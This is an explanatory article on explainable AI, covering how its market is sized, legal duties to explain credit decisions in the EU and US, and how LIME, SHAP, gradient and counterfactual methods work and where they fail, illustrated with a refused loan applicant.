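The explainable AI market is hard to measure precisely because it is unclear what to count. Many of the best-known tools are free, and developers can use them without reporting it to anyone. Cloud companies include explanations in larger services, so an analyst has to decide how much of the bill for a machine-learning platform to count as explainable AI. Consulting is also hard to classify, as is fraud-detection software that displays reasons next to its alerts. Counting the full price of such software makes the market look far larger than counting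 only the explanation feature, for which few suppliers publish a separate price.

Gartner's forecasts are another reason to treat the market estimates for explainable AI with caution. Gartner expects the worldwide market for generative-AI models to exceed $25 billion in 2026. If the estimates are right, companies spent more than a third of that amount on explaining AI in 2025. The two markets cover different products and years, so the comparison cannot disprove the estimates, but it suggests that they include a good deal of ordinary AI software labeled as explainable.

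The firms that publish these figures sell the full reports, often to investors and to suppliers looking for evidence of demand, so they have a reason to define markets broadly and predict growth. Their estimates are best treated as sellers' claims, and they don't measure how many people receive an explanation they can use.

### The legal duty to explain

The law gives some companies a firmer reason to buy explanation tools. CIO Dive said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives customers a right to ask how AI tools make decisions about them and to request human intervention, though the actual right is narrower.

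Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly agreed. In those cases the person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the loan officer makes a real decision himself, these rules may not apply. But in 2023 the EU Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it.

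Lawyers had long disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. The Court addressed this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. She asked how the assessment worked.

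The Court ruled that such a customer can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

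Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that they cannot simply refuse on this ground. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see.

The judgment requires an explanation of what was "actually applied", so a plausible but unfaithful explanation is not enough. Many products do not guarantee a faithful one, and a post hoc tool that only approximates the model might produce an unfaithful one. The Court did not approve or reject any technical method, so companies must work out for themselves whether their tools are faithful enough.

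The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the supplier to make such a system transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions for doing so. If a decision based on the output significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision is not fully automated, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

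The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them shortly beforehand, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. This delays Article 13, but it is unclear whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on remedies and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the same part of the Act as the postponed duties.

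American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone sold explainable AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the required score or its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This requirement has no exception for models too complex for the lender to understand.

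But the reasons can be short. The commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can cite "length of residence" without stating how long would have been enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires many lenders that use a credit score to disclose it, along with the main factors that lowered it. Feature attribution fits these rules well, because a lender can turn the most negative attribution scores into a list of reasons. An applicant who wants to know what to change would get more help from the kind of statement the EU Court suggested.

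All these duties to give reasons concern decisions about people. They apply when a bank lets an AI agent collect an applicant's documents, check them and refuse her loan, however many steps the agent takes. They do not entitle a programmer to an explanation of why a coding agent changed the wrong file. The demand for that explanation comes from the programmer and the company that pays for the agent.

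## How do the best-known explanation methods work?

The best-known post hoc methods belong to four families. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one case. SHAP divides one output among the input features. Gradient methods measure how strongly a neural network's output responds to each part of its input. Counterfactual methods search for a change to the input that would reverse the decision.

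The refused loan applicant can serve as an example for most of them. Suppose the bank's model uses only two facts about her and estimates the risk that she will default. She earns £30,000 and is still repaying another loan. The model puts her risk at 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. An engineer who changes one or both facts and runs the model again gets these results:

| | No existing loan | Existing loan |
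|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Income of £30,000 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At an income of £45,000, an existing loan lowers the estimated risk, perhaps because another lender has already checked the borrower, but at £30,000 it raises the risk, perhaps because the repayments take too much of her income. The numbers are invented, but complex models contain many interactions like this, where the effect of one fact depends on another.

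### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any model that accepts an input and returns an output. The method relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to one case, much as a curved road looks straight over a few metres. It has five steps:

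1. Describe the input as a set of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts. The numbers in this sum are the explanation.

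In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box and x is the input. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for example a limit on how many words the explanation may contain. L measures how badly g reproduces the black box's outputs near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of parts it still has. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width that the user sets. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and one at 2σ gets about 0.02.

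In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. But LIME showed that the model's answer for one message depended on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned a quirk of this collection and would probably do worse on messages from elsewhere.

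LIME's explanation also depends on σ. For the loan applicant, the altered copies replace her income with £45,000, her existing loan with no loan, or both. If all the copies count equally, the best-fitting sum gives 0.35 to her income and 0.05 to her loan. If a copy with one replacement counts half as much as the original and a copy with two counts a quarter as much, the figures become 0.40 and 0.10. As σ shrinks further, they approach 0.50 and 0.20. The bank's model is the same in all these cases, so someone has to decide how wide a neighbourhood is relevant to her case.

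Random sampling also causes variation, since two runs of LIME may use different copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this because it gives distant copies little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves uncertainty that users should not overlook.

LIME can't express some behaviour in the parts it uses. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no patch of the image is responsible, so a list of patches can't explain the label. A weighted sum also fits poorly where the black box is strongly curved even close to the input. With equal weights, for example, the sum for the loan applicant predicts a risk of 0.725, not 0.80. But LIME can report how well the sum fits, so the loan officer would know not to rely on it.

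LIME uses only the model's predictions, but it needs many of them to explain a single one. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations". It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a reward that several people earned together. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. One way to pay them is to let them arrive one at a time and give each the increase in profit that follows. But an employee who arrives early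 may add less than if she had arrived after a colleague whose work depends on hers. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging each employee's contribution over every possible order of arrival.

In SHAP, the features are the employees and the model's output is the profit. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding i. In the first bracket, n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). This bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

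The applicant has two features, which can be added in two orders, each with a weight of one half. A missing feature takes its value from the table's top left cell, which has an income of £45,000 and no existing loan. This gives v(none) = 0.40, v(income) = 0.60, v(existing loan) = 0.30 and v(both) = 0.80.

| Order | Income adds | Existing loan adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
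| Existing loan first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the difference between her risk of 0.80 and the starting point of 0.40. SHAP values always add up this way, so together with the starting point they account for the whole output.

SHAP values can still mislead. A value of 0.05 suggests that the loan hardly matters, but it is the average of a 0.20 increase in her risk in one order and a 0.10 decrease in the other. The value also doesn't predict the effect of paying off the loan, which on her present income would lower her risk by 0.20, to 0.60. If the bank's limit were 0.65 instead of 0.50, that would be enough to get her approved, even though SHAP gives the loan only an eighth of the total.

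Lundberg and Lee defended SHAP by proving that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, as LIME does, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. These are that the effects add up to the output, that absent features get zero, and that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME does not satisfy all three in general, because its users choose the weights by rule of thumb.

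Calculating exact Shapley values is slow because it involves every combination of present and absent features. Ten features give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's solutions, runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. It weights the combinations differently from LIME so that the fit returns the Shapley values. The sum must match the model's output exactly when all the features are present and when none are. Like LIME, Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs. Faster versions exist for linear models, decision trees and neural networks, but they need access to the model's internals.

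### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run if an input such as income is missing, so software that removes a feature has to put something in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) shows that many explanation methods simulate removing features, and that they differ in how they remove them, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the result. LIME, for example, removes part of an image by greying it out.

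The choice of replacement value can change the explanation. The calculation above replaced the applicant's loan with no loan. Suppose the bank instead compares her with a typical customer who earns £45,000 and does have a loan. Her loan is then no different from the comparison, so it gets zero and her income gets 0.50, compared with 0.05 and 0.35 in the first explanation. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different people.

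Sometimes explanations differ only because of how the data is coded. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the replacement for each. If the developers code men as 0, being male gets an attribution of 0 for a male subject, which suggests that his gender made no difference. If they code men as 1 and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same, being male gets −10, which suggests that it lowered his score. Using the average as the replacement solves this problem for linear models, but no real person has the average value of a yes-or-no feature.

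Most tools therefore average over many replacements from real records. One version, called marginal, draws the missing facts from any record, even if they don't fit the remaining facts. It might pair an applicant's age of 19 with someone else's thirty years of employment. The training data contained no one like this, so the model's answer may be meaningless, but it still counts towards the explanation. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists such implausible inputs among the drawbacks of replacement methods that ignore how features depend on one another.

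A conditional version draws replacements only from records that agree with the facts already present. The resulting combinations are realistic, but the method can credit features that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features. The conditional version also gave non-zero values to the other seven, because they were correlated with those three. The version with fixed replacement values gave all seven a value of zero.

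This matters in a discrimination case. A bank could leave gender out of its model and still receive an explanation that assigns influence to gender. That explanation would be false as a description of the calculation, but a regulator might still find it useful because it could reveal that the model uses something closely related to gender. The two versions suit different questions, and a chart labelled "SHAP" does not show which one the software used.

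Sundararajan and Najmi found another problem with the conditional version when it requires exact matches in the data. If no other patient has exactly the same blood pressure or body mass index, a single measurement identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference, so the average over all orders is the same for every feature. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect. Software can treat nearby values as equal, but someone must then decide how close they have to be.

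Shapley values are unique only after someone defines v, the output for each set of features. Sundararajan and Najmi list many definitions from the literature and conclude that they give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They prefer replacing missing features with fixed values and prove a separate uniqueness result for this method. This makes the comparison explicit, but the bank still has to justify its choice of imaginary customer to compare with the applicant.

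### Gradient methods

Developers train a neural network by calculating gradients, which measure how much its output changes when they adjust a parameter very slightly. They can use the same procedure to find out how the output responds to each part of the input. A saliency map displays the result for an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described the method for networks that sort pictures into classes. Close to a given image I, they approximate the score S for a class, such as "dog", by a straight line:

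S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I

For each pixel, w contains the slope of the score at that pixel. The map shows the size of the slope without its sign, and in a colour image it uses the largest of the pixel's three slopes, one for each colour channel. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all pixels at once, so the method takes much less computation than running thousands of altered copies of the image through the network.

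A saliency map shows which pixels would need the least change to affect the score most, but these are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and a saliency map would show nothing, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

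Integrated Gradients, their own method, avoids this by measuring the gradient along the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For an image, the baseline is usually solid black, so the picture brightens from black to its actual state as α goes from 0 to 1. The integral averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and the formula multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's total change of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. As with SHAP, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline.

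Software replaces the integral with a sum over separate steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. They also used the method to examine trained networks, and found that one, which predicted what kind of answer a question called for, had learned to treat the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In another network, which analysed molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions. This led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and their bonds.

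The choice of baseline affects Integrated Gradients just as the choice of replacement values affects SHAP. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it, because it is identical to the baseline. A network could recognise a spider by its black legs, and the method would still assign zero to the fully black pixels in them.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, which have baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one throughout the path from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because neither input raises the output on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one answer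 is "somewhat subjective".

The researchers who proposed integrated gradients turned to mathematical properties because experiments could not settle whether a highlighted feature mattered. If blacking out a highlighted patch lowers the score, the patch may have been important, or the network may never have seen a picture with a hole in it. But the mathematics was less decisive than they had hoped. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique. The paper provides four other sets of properties that do single it out, but these give users no reason to accept the result unless they need those properties.

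Grad-CAM produces a coarser map, meant to show which region of an image supports a particular class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which pass many small filters over an image. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records where it found its pattern. The first layers pick up simple patterns, and the last ones respond to things such as parts of objects while still keeping track of where they are. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and weights each by its average gradient:

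αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat map = ReLU( Σ αₖ Aₖ )

Here y is the score for the chosen class, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which removes regions that count against the class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat, whereas some earlier methods gave almost the same map for both animals.

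The map has only 14 by 14 cells in two widely used networks of the time, and the software stretches it to cover the whole image. The map can show that the network relied on the part of the image showing the cat, but not whether the stripes led the network to choose "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues combined the map with a finer pixel map to bring out such details.

All three gradient methods need access to the network's internal calculations, so a customer who can only send inputs to a supplier's model cannot use them. They also need an output that changes smoothly, and a model made of decision trees has no useful gradients because its output changes in jumps. Yes-or-no inputs, such as whether the applicant has an existing loan, are also a problem because they can't change gradually.

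These methods use internal calculations, but they explain an output in terms of the input. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their work does not address how the features interact or what logic the network follows. Those questions are closer to the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its outputs.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) shows how software can compute a counterfactual explanation. Its example is a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000.

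To find such a statement, software keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input x′ that gives the desired output y′ while staying close to the original input x. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second grows with the distance from the original. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points because a search can get stuck. The different results can serve as alternative explanations. Wachter and colleagues used the gradients of neural networks to guide the search. For a model without gradients, the software would need another way to search.

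The bank's applicant needs a risk of 0.50 or less. With her existing loan, her risk is 0.80 at an income of £30,000 and 0.30 at £45,000. If it falls at a constant rate between those incomes, it reaches 0.50 at £39,000. Paying off the loan alone would lower her risk only to 0.60, but paying it off and earning £37,500 would lower it to 0.50. The bank could therefore tell her to earn £9,000 more, or to clear the loan and earn £7,500 more.

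Which of these is the smaller change depends on d, the measure of distance. Adding pounds to numbers of loans makes no sense without a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a person's value and the middle value. Adding up absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, which are easier to understand than ones that change every feature slightly.

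They showed how much this choice matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance and no scaling, the search tended to change earlier grades, because these cover a narrow range of numbers. One student's grade average would have had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, above the usual American maximum of 4. Race also took fractional and negative values until the researchers restricted it to the two codes in the data. With their preferred distance, earlier grades stayed the same and most students received a plain statement, such as that an exam score of 34.0 would have been enough.

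Two students, both Black, got explanations that required a different exam score and being white. They couldn't change their race, but the explanations were evidence that the model treated them differently because of it. The explanations for white students never mentioned race, although the same model used it for everyone. A counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on, so a bank can't show that its model ignores race by producing explanations that don't mention it.

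Changes can also be out of reach for less obvious reasons. The applicant can't decide to earn £39,000. If she finds a better-paid job, she will have been with her employer for only a few weeks, and a fuller model might count that against her. The basic method changes one feature and holds the rest constant, as if they were independent. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others. They also argue that accurate models of cause and effect are hard to build and to explain to the public. They suggest offering several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

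That helps, but the explanation still applies only to the current model. If the bank replaces that model before she applies again, an income of £39,000 may no longer be enough, and the explanation does not commit the bank to approving her.

The smallest change that makes a network relabel an image is often too slight for people to see. Researchers who study attacks on neural networks use much the same search to produce such images deliberately. The altered image meets the mathematical definition of a counterfactual, but telling someone to change a few hundred pixels imperceptibly explains very little. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee this for images.

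### Reading a points score

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." The bank's imaginary model is small enough to show this. For the four cases in the table, a loan officer could use a points card and get the same results:

- Start with 40 points.
- Add 20 if the applicant earns £30,000 and not £45,000.
- Subtract 10 if she has an existing loan.
- Add 30 if both apply.
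- Refuse the loan if the total is above 50.

The applicant's total is 40 + 20 − 10 + 30, or 80 points. The card shows that an existing loan raises an applicant's score unless her income is low. SHAP's two numbers don't show this, because they split the 30 points for the combination equally between the two features. Income gets 20 + 15 = 35, and the loan gets −10 + 15 = 5. No one could reconstruct the card from 35 and 5. A LIME explanation made of separate effects can't represent the combination either, and a counterfactual shows her only the result of one change.

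Without the fourth line, the methods would agree much more closely. Income would add 20 points in every order, so SHAP would give it 20, and LIME would give the same answer at any width. Much of the disagreement comes from summarising interactions in a short list of numbers. But explaining even a simple sum requires a comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying a weight by a person's value implicitly compares that person with someone whose value is zero.

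Like MYCIN's rules, the card is a faithful explanation because it also produces the decision, whereas a post hoc explanation has to be tested for faithfulness. But the card doesn't scale well. With 30 facts about each applicant there are 435 possible pairs, and a card that listed them all would be unreadable. Its designers have to leave most of them out, which may reduce accuracy. Points cards are also impractical for tasks such as recognising cats from pixels.

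### What the methods take for granted

LIME, SHAP, gradient methods and counterfactuals all start from a complete and fixed input. In a loan application, for example, the applicant's income and loan amount are on the form before the model runs, and the model's answer does not change them. This lets the software change one fact, keep the others the same, and attribute the difference in output to that fact.

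These methods also need a defined output to explain, normally a number such as a risk or a class score. The user has to choose this number, which is easy for a lending model but harder for a system that writes a page of text. A developer could explain the probability of one word, but a person who asks why the system gave that advice is rarely asking about one word.

Finally, someone must be able to run the model many times without much expense or harm, and get comparable answers each time. LIME used 5,000 queries in the example above, and Integrated Gradients typically needs 20 to 300. A saliency map needs only one backward pass, but checking it by altering the input requires more runs. Scoring the same loan application 5,000 times harms nobody and leaves the bank's records unchanged.

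*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes this setting as a fixed mapping, y = f(x), from one input to one output, and contrasts it with an agent's trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. A coding agent that fixes a bug creates much of its own input, since each file it opens and each test it runs affects what it reads next. Its output is a series of actions, some of which change the files it is working on. Repeating a ten-minute run 5,000 times in succession would take almost 35 days, and someone would have to restore the files before each run.

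## Do the explanations match what the model does?

LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods always produce an explanation, but nothing in it shows whether it is faithful to the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the "ground truth" needed to check an explanation, the model's real reasons, is usually unavailable. Researchers therefore have to test explanations indirectly, for example by damaging the model and checking whether the explanation changes.

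### Randomising the network

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses in its calculations. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the network has learned, so a map of the pixels it relies on should change. If the map stays the same, it never depended on what the network had learned, and a developer can't use it to find the network's faults.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on a widely used network that recognises objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

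Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, the combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM that Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out details such as a cat's stripes, also failed.

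The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. People could still make out the photographed bird in the map after several stages of randomisation. But positive and negative attributions were scrambled, and when the comparison included their signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are noise.

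Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each image, as it might for a network that had learned to recognise digits. If a method produces the same map of a CT scan for a network trained on the real diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

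The researchers compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some saliency methods produced very similar pictures. A doctor who sees a tumour's outline highlighted may conclude that the model found the tumour, even though an edge detector would have highlighted the same outline.

### Problems with the randomisation test

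Later work found that the test can pass bad methods and fail good ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a method returning pure noise would pass easily, because two unrelated patches of noise don't resemble each other. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which may partly explain why they did well.

A faithful method may also produce maps that change little when a network's upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map shouldn't highlight the lake before or after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry information past the randomised layers.

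Binder and colleagues then blurred parts of each image and checked whether the network's score fell most when they blurred the parts a method had marked as important. In this test, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its earlier result. But this test isn't decisive either, because a network may react to the blur itself, just as it may to a blacked-out patch.

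The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained networks to classify only one of several objects in each image, so the researchers knew which object a good map should highlight, and Guided Backpropagation passed. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two fixes to the original test. One averages over samples to reduce the influence of noise, and the other replaces the comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complex an explanation becomes after randomisation.

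Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of Binder's criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, whose maps barely change when the last three layers are randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. That would have looked like a clear failure in 2018, but the paper treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

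The choice of similarity measure can also decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a model's built-in maps from before and after randomisation scored 0.963 on one common similarity measure, where 1 means identical. Yet the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient. If Binder and colleagues are right, calling them necessary is also too strong, at least for the version that randomises only the upper layers. The warning against judging maps by their appearance has held up better than the original list of which methods passed and failed.

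### The disagreement problem

Another way to look for unfaithful explanations is to run several methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, and 22 said they almost always did this. Twenty-one often found that the explanations disagreed. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

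The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. One dataset came from COMPAS, software that rates the risk that American defendants will reoffend. Although the dataset has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings for a neural network, meaning features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

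The methods disagreed more about text. For a model that sorted news by topic, the researchers compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words appeared in the same position on both lists. For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored whole regions or individual pixels. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of slightly noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001 for pixels.

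Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the cases where they saw a disagreement, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition makes an explanation plausible, but choosing on that basis could favour one that doesn't reflect what the model does.

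In the paper, 12 of the 14 participants (86%) who had encountered conflicting explanations at work either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong, like the two SHAP values for the refused applicant's loan. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such differences to how a method replaces missing features and how it treats interactions between features. It looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree. A bank could use this to warn loan officers about applicants whose explanations depend heavily on the method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) tests explanations of models that detect floods in radar images, and reports that even a single method can give different explanations when its settings change.

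Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two calculations are so similar that they are likely to share the same faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to train models so that different methods agree more often. This spares users some confusion, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

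Attributions can differ even when everyone uses the same explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models with matching predictions, and found that models of different types still received different attributions. Each attribution might be faithful to its own model, but a bank could change the reasons it gives for its refusals by switching to another type of model, without changing whom it refuses.

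*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves that no ranking of features can always be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly related. Suppose the bank records both an applicant's salary and her total income, which are nearly the same. One training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on income. A faithful ranking must change between these models, so it is not stable. If the ranking stays the same, it is wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete.

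A computer has checked the proof, which rules out errors in the logic but doesn't show how often real data meet the proof's conditions. The preprint gets around the problem by explaining a group of models together. That helps a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but a rejected applicant needs an explanation of the specific model used to refuse her.

### What a feature's score does not reveal

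*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution doesn't generally show that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a zero doesn't generally show that the feature doesn't matter. Users often draw both conclusions. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison data. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

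Suppose a bank's model estimates risk from income alone. It gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a risk of 0.80 and a customer who earns £45,000 a risk of 0.40. Because income is the only feature, any complete explanation method must attribute the whole difference of 0.40 to it.

In one possible model, risk falls steadily between the two incomes. In another, it first rises to 0.90 at £33,000 and then falls to 0.40 at £45,000. A pay rise of £2,000 would lower the applicant's risk under the first model and raise it under the second. The attribution is 0.40 in both cases, so she can't tell from it which to expect.

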